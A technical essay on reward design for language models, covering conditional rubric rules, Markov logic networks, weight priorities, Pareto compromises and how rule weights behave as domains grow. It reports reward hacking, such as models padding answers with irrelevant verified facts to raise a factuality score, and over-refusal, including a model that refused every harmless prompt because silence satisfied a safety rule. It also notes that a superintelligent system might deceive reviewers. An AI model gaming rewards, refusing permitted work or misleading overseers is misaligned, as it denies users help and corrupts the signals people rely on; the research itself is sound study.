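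Experiments in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) help separate the two explanations. After standard rubric training on medical questions, the model's answers were nearly four times as long, and a judge without the rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers 3.1% of the time. Raising the weights of criteria about what to avoid brought this win rate to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct, brought it to 4.3%. The researchers then checked each sentence for the same two properties and defined precision as the share that passed. Combining precision with coverage through a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low, raised the win rate to 44.0%. A more careful test of which sentences were necessary raised it to 68.0%.

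Much of the improvement must come from checking every sentence and giving precision half the weight, rather than from changing the combination rule. In a control that used a simple average of precision and coverage, which is a weighted sum, precision reached 55.3%, slightly above the 53.2% from the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean did protect coverage, which was 32.5% compared with 26.2% under the simple average.

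*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training. If the choice of which to leave out does not depend on the response, the average reward is still a weighted sum of the same criteria. The exponential formula then gives nearly the same target, so any benefit would have to come mainly from how training proceeds.

In all these cases the models included too much. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), which searches for responses that exploit rubrics, also found that exploits "add content and seldom withhold it". Under 1% of its cases were correct but minimal answers that benefited from a missing criterion. This pattern is to be expected when nine-tenths of the weight rewards including content. Conditional rules, by contrast, create an incentive to leave content out.

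### Making the condition false

A non-smoker satisfies the rule Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x) automatically, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. With one person and this single rule at weight w, only the world with a healthy smoker breaks the rule, and the probability of smoking is

P(Smokes) = (e^w + 1) / (3e^w + 1)

At weight 0, the probability of smoking and the probability of cancer given smoking are both 50%. At weight 2, the probability of cancer given smoking rises to 88%, as intended, but the probability of smoking falls to 36%, and it approaches one third as the weight grows. The probability of the world with a healthy smoker drops from 25% to 4.3%, and the lost 20.7 points are split equally among the other three worlds. Only one of those contains a smoker with cancer, so two-thirds of the improvement comes from worlds with no smoker.

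This need not distort an MLN fitted to data, because the network can include a separate weight on Smokes(x), which fitting sets so that the average number of smokers matches the data. In the example at weight 2, adding a weight of 0.57 on smoking returns its probability to 50% and leaves the 88% unchanged. Someone who writes a reward by hand has to add this correction deliberately.

The same thing happens in reward training, with the reference model deciding how the probability is shared out. Suppose that a developer rewards the rule "if the response gives a dosage, it cites a source". The reference model gives a dosage with a source in 10% of responses, a dosage without one in 60%, and no dosage in 30%. This table applies the exponential formula with a reward weight of 2β, which is a rule weight of 2:

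| What earns the reward | Gives a dosage | Cites a source, when it gives one | Dosage without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference model) | 70% | 14% | 60% |
| "If dosage, then source" | 38% | 55% | 17% |
| "Dosage and source" | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| "If dosage, then source", plus a correction for giving a dosage | 70% | 55% | 31% |

The conditional rule holds in 40% of the reference model's responses and 83% of the trained model's, but most of the rise comes from responses with no dosage. Rewarding only the combination of a dosage and a source leads the model to volunteer dosages instead. The correction in the last row is a rule weight of 1.35 on giving a dosage, which has to be that large because the reference model rarely cites sources. On a prompt where the model already cites a source half the time, the right correction would be 0.57, so no single bonus works for every prompt.

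Mu and colleagues met an extreme case of this with their human-ranked data. A model from the first training run scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. The statement "Any help that the response gives is safe" is true of a response that gives no help. The model refused these prompts because only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts in its training data included a refusal as a bad example. The researchers added more such examples and trained again, but the resulting model, which is the human-data model described earlier, still refused about 15% of harmless requests. Their rule-based reward corrects for this by explicitly penalizing refusals of harmless requests.

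Rewording a reward as a penalty makes no difference. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, a response earns |w| for each bad property that the judge does not find in it. Subtracting |w| for each bad property the judge does find would change the total only by a constant, which cancels in the exponential formula. Likewise, a reward for "if S then C" has the same effect as a penalty for "S without C". In both versions, a silent response scores as well as one that complies.

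*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) changes the incentive with vetoes. If a check detects a known exploit in an image, a positive preference reward for that image drops to zero, while a zero or negative reward stays the same. A poor image therefore gets no extra reward for being free of exploits.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent which criteria depend on which with a Bayesian network, a relative of the MLN with directed links. When a criterion applies only under some condition, they multiply its score by the estimated probability that the condition holds. For softer prerequisites, the criterion keeps 20% or 60% of its score if the condition fails. Compared with an ordinary weighted sum, this raised average scores over three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6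 to 73.9 for another. Writing the conditions into the text of the criteria and keeping the weighted sum gave about half the gain. Strict yes-or-no gating did worse than the weighted sum, which the researchers attribute to noisy judgments removing credit that the response deserved.

Their method stops a response from earning credit for a criterion that does not apply, but it does not remove the incentive to avoid meeting a criterion's condition. In one of their examples, a response should be penalized for omitting a disclaimer about uncertainty only if it gives clinical advice. With accurate yes-or-no judgments, this penalty has the same effect as the rule "if advice, then disclaimer", and a model can avoid it by giving no advice. A conditional bonus, as in the "dosage and source" row of the table, instead encourages the model to meet the condition.

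### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Factual accuracy is a natural place to look for this effect. "If the response makes a claim, the claim is supported" has one grounding per claim, and a model can break it less often by claiming less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such a reward. An automatic checker, VeriScore, splits a response into claims and looks for evidence on the web. If F of the T claims have support, the reward is

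F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The reward's first term is the share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and the third discourages irrelevant answers. A response in the wrong format scores −1. Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone leads to much shorter and less detailed answers, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, also says that the extra terms protect against overly short responses.

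Averages over six benchmarks give a different picture:

| Reward | λ | μ | Claims with support | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
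| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With accuracy as the only objective, the total number of claims fell by 12%, from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. Models gamed the reward by giving irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The reward for detail made this problem worse, and the relevance check fixed it. Chen and colleagues set the weight on detail to zero for the main model they report.

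The "+ 1" in the formula may explain why the model did not stop making claims altogether. Chen and colleagues include it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives a response with no claims a score of 0, one supported claim 0.5 and ten supported claims 0.91. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the current score, F/(T + 1). The model can therefore raise its expected score by dropping doubtful claims and by adding safe ones, whether or not the safe ones answer the question.

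The model did say less when it was trained without this term. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. That share rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The fine-tuning also taught the model to write out its reasoning first, which may explain part of the drop. For another method, which learns from pairs of answers, they used only pairs that differed in length by no more than about 10%, because the more accurate answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to be brief. Automatic judges produced all these figures, and no human checked them.

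### Neural networks trained on soft rules

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, train networks on if-then rules. The network assigns degrees of truth between 0 and 1 to a rule's condition (a) and conclusion (c). A formula combines these into a degree of truth for the whole rule, and training adjusts the network to raise it. The formula's slope with respect to each value determines how much of the correction goes to raising c and how much to lowering a.

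One common choice is 1 − a + ac, the Reichenbach implication. It is the probability that "if S then C" holds when S and C are independent with probabilities a and c. Suppose that a network rates a person as 0.9 a smoker and 0.2 a cancer patient. The formula raises the conclusion at a rate of a = 0.9 and lowers the condition at a rate of 1 − c = 0.8, so nearly half of the correction goes into denying that the person smokes. Other formulas divide it differently:

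| Implication | Formula | Raise C / lower S, at a = 0.9, c = 0.2 | Raise C / lower S, at a = 0.6, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + c) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) shows that the first three share a symmetry. They are S-implications, which define "if S then C" as "not S, or C" and treat the conclusion and the negated condition alike. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), a wider study, describes the case where c = 1 − a as a "distrust" option, because the correction then goes equally to both sides. The MLN has the same symmetry. In the one-person example at weight 2, smoking becomes 13.8 percentage points less likely and cancer 13.8 percentage points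 more likely.

The Gödel implication never changes the condition, so a network cannot learn to satisfy the rule by denying the condition. But if the network is wrong about the condition, for example by predicting that a nonsmoker smokes, training on the rule adds a second mistake, about cancer. In reward training, the correction for giving a dosage similarly keeps the model giving dosages as often as before, even if it should give fewer.

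A rule can also hold for the wrong reason when its condition is true. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study networks that recognise concepts, then apply fixed logical rules to them to predict a label. Such a network can predict labels accurately from concepts that do not mean what the designer intended. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

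*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) gives an example in which a network has to recognise each of three bits as 0 or 1, and a rule then computes whether the number of ones is odd. Training checks only the final answer. A network that mistakes 0 for 1 and 1 for 0 in the first two bits, but reads the third correctly, gets every answer right, because flipping two bits doesn't change whether the number of ones is odd. DeepProbLog, a system that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, learned shortcuts on this task.

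The rule allows 4⁸, or 65,536, readings that fit the training data perfectly, and only one is correct. This is because there are eight combinations of three bits, and a network that reads the bits together can read each combination as any of the four with the same parity without affecting the answer. The paper studies two remedies. The first, reconstruction, requires that the original input be recoverable from the concepts. This rules out readings that merge different inputs but still leaves 4! × 4! = 576, including the one that reverses two bits. The second, concept supervision, trains the network on labels for the concepts themselves. Labels for all eight combinations leave only the correct reading, but someone has to provide them. The network's design can also rule out wrong readings. If the network reads each bit separately, 4 readings remain, and if it also uses the same reader for all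 three bits, only the correct one remains.

Larger tasks rarely allow such a clean solution. After analyzing several remedies, Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are "difficult to deal with". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), later work found that the common assumption that concepts are independent keeps a model from representing its uncertainty about their combinations, which makes shortcuts harder to notice.

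In a rule-based reward, the grader must recognise concepts. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand, proposition by proposition, and used the labels to tune the grader's instructions, a form of concept supervision. The smallest grader matched 44% of these labels and the largest 94%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests, while their safety scores stayed about the same. A developer who tracked only safety would not have noticed that the grader was misclassifying the propositions.

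## Choosing weights so that the most important rule wins

Even when every rule is written as its author intended and every check is accurate, lesser rules can jointly outweigh the most important one. In the three-person network, Bob is friends with Anna, who smokes. If a medical test shows that Bob has no cancer, he still smokes in the most probable world, because smoking breaks the smoking rule once, for a penalty of 1.5, while not smoking would break the friendship rule twice, for a penalty of 2.2 (1.1 each time). To prevent this, the smoking rule would need a weight above 2.2.

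### How heavy is heavy enough

Take a domain of fixed size and consider only the most probable world. A rule's weight is safe if it exceeds the most that all the lighter rules together could gain from one extra violation of it. At worst, the lighter rules go from completely broken to completely satisfied. If rule j has Nⱼ groundings, the condition for rule k is

w_k > Σ wⱼ · Nⱼ, summed over all rules j lighter than k

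The proof compares two worlds, A and B, that break every rule above k equally often, while A breaks rule k at least one time fewer than B. Rule k puts A ahead by at least w_k. The lighter rules can put B ahead by at most Σ wⱼ · Nⱼ, which is less than w_k by the condition, so A has the larger sum. If the condition holds for every rule, the world with fewer violations of the most important rule on which two worlds differ always has the larger sum. The most probable world then has the fewest possible violations of the top rule, the fewest of the second rule among the worlds that remain, and so on.

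With three priority levels of 100 groundings each and a lowest weight of 1, the second weight must exceed 100 and the third must exceed 100 × 1 + 100 × 101 = 10,200, so the smallest whole-number weights are 1, 101 and 10,201. These are the place values of a three-digit number in base 101, where each digit is a count from 0 to 100. No change in the later digits can make up for a change in the first.

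The bound assumes that every grounding could fail at once, and knowing how the rules interact can lower it. The friendship rule has 9 groundings, so a smoking weight above 9.9 is always safe. But three of those groundings pair a person with themselves and cannot fail, and three people can form at most four mismatched ordered pairs, so a weight above 4.4 is enough.

The same condition applies to a reward, with the smallest possible drop in the primary score in place of one violation and the range of each auxiliary score in place of its number of groundings. The reward of 1 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity meets this condition with a margin of 0.8. However, strict priorities among many components require very large weights. If the 34 components of the OCRia-1 reward were yes-or-no checks in strict order, each weight would have to be about double the one before, and the largest would be 2³³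 (about 8.6 billion) times the smallest.

Under a KL penalty, only the ratio of weight to β matters, and weights of 1, 101 and 10,201 are too far apart for any β to give all three levels a moderate influence. At β = 1, one violation at the top level divides a response's odds by e^10,201. Raising β to 2,000 lowers the top level's ratio to about 5.1, but then satisfying all 100 groundings of the lowest rule improves a response's odds by only 5%.

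### Priority levels and ranked constraints

Answer set programming, a kind of logic programming for search problems, has built-in priorities. A solver looks for stable models, which are sets of statements that the program's rules support. Programmers can add weak constraints, each with a weight and a level, that penalize a stable model for violating them. The solver compares penalties at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties. Lee and Wang (2016), in *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics*, rely on an earlier result that "levels can be compiled into weights". The bound above gives one way to do this.

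Lee and Wang then combine stable models with MLN weights and prove that the solver's best models are exactly the most probable ones in the combined language. The equivalence covers only the best models. In their example, one stable model has a penalty of 1 and the other has a penalty of 2. The solver returns the first, but the combined language still gives the second a probability of 27%.

Giving every rule infinite weight doesn't rank the rules. In another of their examples, one database lists Jo as a resident bird and another as a migratory bird, while three background rules say that resident birds are birds, that migratory birds are birds, and that no bird is both resident and migratory. If the two database entries and the three background rules all have infinite weight, three possible worlds each break only one rule, so each has a probability of one third. In one of them, Jo is both resident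 and migratory. Lowering the weight of the resident entry to 2 and the migratory entry to 1 makes that world impossible. Jo is then resident with probability 67%, migratory with probability 24%, and not a bird with probability 9%. Combining infinite and finite weights gives two levels of priority, hard rules over soft ones, and any further levels have to come from the sizes of the finite weights.

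Linguists have debated whether a grammar ranks its constraints or weights them. In both theories, the grammar picks the pronunciation that best satisfies conflicting constraints. Optimality Theory ranks the constraints, so a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. Harmonic Grammar gives them weights and adds up the penalties. *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics* (Pater, 2009) compares the two theories on words that Japanese has borrowed from English.

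One constraint, with weight 1.5, is to keep the borrowed word's voiced consonants, such as b, d and g, unchanged. The other two, with weight 1 each, are to avoid two such consonants in one word and to avoid long voiced consonants.

| Borrowed word | Penalty if it stays voiced | Penalty if one consonant loses its voicing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bobu* (Bob) | 1 (two voiced consonants) | 1.5 | Stays *bobu* |
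| *webbu* (web) | 1 (long voiced consonant) | 1.5 | Stays *webbu* |
| *doggu* (dog) | 2 (both) | 1.5 | Becomes *dokku* |

Japanese speakers say either *doggu* or *dokku*, but they judge the corresponding changes to *bobu* and *webbu* unacceptable. No ranking of these three constraints produces this pattern. The constraint on keeping voiced consonants must outrank both of the others to rule out the changes to *bobu* and *webbu*, but that ranking also rules out *dokku*. Linguists call this pattern a gang effect, because two constraints with low weights together outweigh a third that outweighs each of them alone.

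A supporter of ranking can add a fourth constraint that is broken only when a word has both faults. Pater replies that there is no account of how children would learn such combined constraints, and that these constraints also predict sound patterns found in no known language. *Cumulativity by default in phonotactic learning?* (Breiss, 2020) reports experiments with artificial languages in which people showed gang effects without having been taught them. This supports weighting as a description of human grammar, but gang effects are a problem for someone who wants a rule to take priority.

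Pater also shows when gang effects cannot happen. Some languages, such as Russian, remove the voicing from consonants at the end of a word. In an invented word like *dagbad*, each consonant that ends a syllable either keeps its voicing and breaks one constraint once, or loses it and breaks another once. The heavier constraint therefore wins however small the difference in weight and however long the word. The weight that a primary objective needs depends on how much auxiliary reward a response can gain by failing that objective once. In the medical rubrics of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a response could more than make up for leaving out its key advice by naming one more relevant item.

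### The best world and a typical world

Multiplying every weight by the same factor does not change which world is most probable, but it does change how often a sample differs from that world. Suppose there are 100 unrelated statements, each with weight 5 on being true. In the most probable world, all of them are true, as they would be with any positive weight. Each world with exactly one false statement is e⁵, or about 148, times less probable, but there are 100 such worlds, so together they are about two-thirds as probable as the most probable world. Including worlds with more false statements, a sampled world has at least one violation 49% of the time. Reducing this to 1% requires a weight of about 9.2 on each statement.

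In reward training, the reference model's probability of breaking a rule takes the place of the number of violating worlds. Suppose that a share p of its responses satisfies the primary objective, and that each of these scores at least m more than every response that fails. The exponential formula then gives

odds of failure ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−m/β)

For correctness and brevity, m is 0.8. If the reference model is right 30% of the time, the formula guarantees 99% accuracy once β is below about 0.147. If it is right 0.1% of the time, β must be below 0.070, and if it is never right, no value of β is small enough. Whether the gap between the weights is large enough therefore depends on both β and the difficulty of the problem.

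This guarantee also assumes that training can directly raise the probability of correct responses. In practice, a model often cannot distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, and training can change only how long it reasons. The bound then no longer applies, because it relies on each response being either right or wrong, while average accuracy can fall by an arbitrarily small amount. This is why the brief policy with 60% accuracy could outscore the longer one with 70% in the earlier example. To stop the full range of brevity from outweighing a loss of 0.1 percentage points in accuracy, brevity's weight would have to be below 0.001.

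### Compromises that no weights select

A developer may want to balance objectives instead of giving one strict priority. Suppose a model can answer a question about a medicine in three ways. The first answer is detailed but has no warnings, the second has only warnings, and the third has some of each. Their scores for detail and safety are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With positive weights w₁ and w₂, the totals are w₁, w₂ and 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The third total is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, so the third answer always loses to one of the first two.

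The third answer is nevertheless Pareto optimal, which means that no other option improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the general case. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its scores, weighted sums select only points on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points, so they can't select a compromise that lies inside that edge.

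Randomised policies remove the dent in the Pareto front. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and second answers scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which beats the third answer on both objectives. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that when policies can be random, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights. Weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if only deterministic policies are allowed.

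The coin toss solves the problem only if we care about the average across users. Half the users would get detailed advice without warnings and the other half warnings without advice, although each might have preferred the third answer. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, using a commuter who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. Grand-Clément (2026) adds in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a randomised policy can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when it determines which treatment a patient gets.

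Weights are also a poor way to control the mixture. With equal weights, every mixture of the first two answers earns the same reward, so the weights don't determine which one training produces. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always gives the first answer. Qiu and colleagues describe this problem for any set of Pareto-optimal policies that lie on a flat edge.

A KL penalty turns these jumps into gradual changes. Suppose that the reference model gives the third answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The exponential formula gives:

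| β | Third answer, equal weights | Third answer, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | First answer, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 13% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 3% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The third answer survives at moderate β only because the reference model favours it. With equal weights, training makes it less common at every β, so a developer who sees a good balance early on should expect to lose it as the penalty weakens. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same formula with the current policy as the base at each step. Repeating this step with the same reward gradually eliminates the compromise answer, as lowering β does.

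Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights are a poor choice for language models because they provably miss compromises that lie in a dent in the Pareto front. The theorem about randomised policies weakens this argument, since language models sample their responses, but doesn't refute it. A single neural network may be unable to represent every mixture of two policies, and even if it can, training may not find the mixture.

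### Setting weights by hand

According to Hayes and colleagues, an engineer usually designs a reward by guessing some weights, training an agent, and adjusting the weights until the agent's behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process", because the engineer tries a few settings and stops at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best. In one case, researchers used a single hand-designed reward to train a controller to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later study that compared several ways of combining the two goals found better controllers.

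They also warn that doubling the weight on power output need not double the power that an agent produces. The results of Lu and colleagues show how loose the connection can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with yes-or-no rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity:

| Algorithm | Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
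|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 97.0% |
| RLOO | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 82.7% | 677 | 96.5% |
| RLOO | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.0% | 565 | 96.7% |

RLOO is another algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Each figure is an average over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints of a run. Halving the weight on accuracy did not lower accuracy with either algorithm, so the larger weight did not produce a more accurate model. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be noise.

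Hayes and colleagues also object that choosing weights makes engineers responsible for trade-offs that belong to others, such as a government balancing irrigation against flood risk. They add that people change their minds, and an agent trained on one set of weights then needs retraining. They recommend computing a range of good policies first and letting the decision-makers choose among the outcomes. For a large language model this takes a lot of compute, since each policy may need its own training run.

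Another difficulty is putting objectives on comparable scales so that none dominates the rest. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list this as an unsolved problem in their essay on why learning with several objectives could matter for AI safety. The dominance bound shows how to give one objective priority over the others, but it doesn't help with this problem.

### Is a single number enough?

These difficulties are part of a larger dispute about whether one number can represent everything an agent should care about. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, which they note can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case, whose solutions do not usually carry over to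 the general problem. Richard Sutton, one of the four authors, had gone further in 2015. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, he said after a talk on the subject that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answer that a scalar reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. They object that a weighted sum cannot reach compromises that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which a second objective counts only when the first is tied. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues worry about the safety of such an agent, which they compare to the thought experiment in which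 a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

The objection about dents applies to weighted sums, not to all scalar rewards. If each answer about the medicine is rewarded with the lower of its two scores, the three answers get 0, 0 and 0.4. The compromise now gets the highest reward, and tossing a coin between the other two earns nothing. Hayes and colleagues point out that non-linear combinations cause problems when rewards arrive step by step, because the total is no longer a sum over steps. A language model that gets one score at the end of its response does not have this problem.

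The objection about lexicographic orderings is correct for averages but not for counts. With three priority levels of 100 groundings each, the weights 1, 101 and 10,201 represent the ordering exactly. If accuracy and brevity can each take any value between 0 and 1, no formula, linear or otherwise, can represent an ordering that always puts accuracy first. Each value of accuracy would need its own interval of scores, running from least to most brief, and none of these intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more values of accuracy than fractions. This limit has little practical importance, since hardly anyone would give up all brevity for a billionth of a percentage point of accuracy. A developer who can name the smallest loss of accuracy that matters can find a finite weight large enough that no gain in brevity outweighs that loss.

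Other researchers have asked more generally which goals a scalar reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, and gives an efficient method for finding such a reward when one exists. A score for a whole response is less restricted, because it can depend on everything in the response. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out axioms that preferences must satisfy for a scalar reward to capture them. A standard axiom in this field, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who puts accuracy strictly first violates this axiom. If A is correct and brief, B is correct and long, and C is wrong, then any chance of C, however small, makes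 the gamble worse than B.

A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether learning with several objectives is just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated reward, since the agent still maximises one number. But the commenter saw advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and change how they are combined while the agent is running. Vamplew and colleagues make similar points, and this is the strongest part of their case. With a single score, the only explanation for a choice is that it scored higher, whereas separate scores show which objective was sacrificed. They concede that a superintelligent system might deceive the people who review those scores. For today's models, recording each component separately takes almost no extra work, even when the training reward is their sum.

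## What the weights mean when a rule covers many more cases

The dominance bound applies to a domain of fixed size, but people rarely set weights for only one domain. They fit an MLN to a small group and use it on a large one, or tune a reward on short tasks and train on long ones. The weights stay the same while the number of groundings grows, which changes the balance between the rules.

In the earlier example of 100 unrelated statements with weight 5, all of them are true at once 51% of the time. With 1,000 such statements, one for each object in a larger domain, this falls to 0.1%. Raising it to 99% would take a weight of about 11.5, compared with 9.2 for 100 statements, because the required weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements.

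The total weight of a rule about pairs grows much faster. A single statement of weight 10 outweighs a rule of weight 0.1 on ordered pairs only while n is below 10. At n = 10 the hundred pairs also total 10, and at n = 100 the pairs total 1,000. The weight on the single statement would have to grow with the square of n to keep outweighing the rule.

The smoking network is an extreme case. With weights of 1.5 on the smoking rule and 1.1 on the friendship rule, the probability that a given person smokes is 27% in a group of three, 0.8% in a group of ten and practically zero in a group of a hundred. Neither rule was meant to make smoking rare. But a non-smoker satisfies the smoking rule automatically, so the rule multiplies a world's probability by 0.61 for each smoker in it. The friendship rule multiplies it by 0.44 for each pair of people who differ. In a group of a hundred, a lone smoker differs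 from 99 people, so mixed groups are extremely unlikely. Almost always, either everyone smokes or nobody does, and the first is only 0.61¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the second.

### Limits that do not depend on the weight

Poole, Buchman and colleagues (2014), in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, studied a single statement Q that rules link to a statement R(x) about each object. In an MLN of this kind, the log odds of Q are a straight line in n:

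log odds of Q = a + b · n

where a and b depend on the weights. If b is positive, Q becomes certain as the domain grows. If b is negative, Q becomes impossible, and only if b is exactly zero does the size of the domain make no difference. The weights therefore decide the direction and the speed, but they cannot make Q settle at, say, 80%.

For example, take the single rule that the alarm goes off if anyone smokes, Smokes(x) ⇒ Alarm, with weight w. If the alarm is on, every possible pattern of smoking satisfies the rule. If it is off, each smoker breaks the rule once. Adding up the worlds gives

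P(Alarm) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + e^(−w))/2)^n)

| Weight | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 62% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A weight of 0.1 barely affects the alarm when the rule covers one person, but makes the alarm almost certain when it covers a hundred. Once the alarm is almost always on, the rule no longer affects who smokes, so the probability that a given person smokes tends to 50% at every positive weight. Weitkämper (2021) proved both limits in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks*. In *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out that probabilities in large domains can tend to a constant between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the weights, correcting the earlier impression that they always go to 0 or 1.

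This may not show up in data from a small domain. Poole and colleagues compare two formulas for the log odds, 0.01n² − n + 16 and −0.01n² − 0.2n + 8. Both give a probability near 100% at n = 0, 50% at n = 20 and near 0% at n = 50. At n = 100 the first is back near 100%, while the second is still near 0%. They advise choosing rules by whether their behaviour in large domains makes sense, as well as by how well the weights fit. For instance, they would expect a person's age to be related to the number of films the person has rated, but not to become certain when that number is very large. With the simplest rules linking age to each rated film, the number of films either has no effect or eventually makes the person's age certain.

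Koponen (2025) proved in *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* that increasing the size of the domain can completely undo the effect of a large weight. Her rule forbids any object from being connected to k or more others, where k is a fixed number of at least 2. In a domain of fixed size, the probability that the rule holds everywhere tends to 1 as the weight grows, as it does for any rule that some world can satisfy. But at any fixed weight, that probability tends to 0 as the domain grows.

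Suppose that the limit is one friend each, friendship is mutual and everyone is already in a pair. One extra friendship gives two people a second friend. This breaks four groundings, because each person's two friends can fill the rule's variables in either order. At weight 5, the extra friendship makes a world e²⁰, or about 485 million, times less probable. But n people have nearly n²/2 possible extra friendships, which is more than 485 million once n exceeds about 31,000. Beyond that point, the worlds with one extra friendship are together more probable than the worlds with none.

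The same rule still holds in almost all cases. Another of Koponen's theorems covers rules with more variables than any of their relations has places. For the rule about two friends, it implies that a large domain almost certainly has at most 0.69n²/w violations out of n³ groundings. At weight 1 and n = 1,000, that is less than 0.07% of them. So even a small weight keeps the rate of violations low in a large domain, but no fixed weight prevents them all. A developer therefore has to decide whether a low rate is acceptable, as it may be for awkward sentences, or whether the rule must never be broken, as with leaked passwords.

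Koponen also has a positive result. If the only predicate describes single objects, such as being coloured or not, then the proportion of coloured objects in a large domain settles near one of finitely many values. The rules and weights determine these values, and anyone can calculate them without knowing n. In one example, an ordered pair with exactly one coloured object is worth 2 and a pair with none is worth 1. If a share α of the objects is coloured, the average pair is worth

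4α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²

which is highest at α = 1/3. In large domains about a third of the objects are coloured. The tendency is already clear with six objects, of which exactly two are coloured with a probability of 82% (Koponen's weights are powers of 2 instead of e, which makes no difference to the limit).

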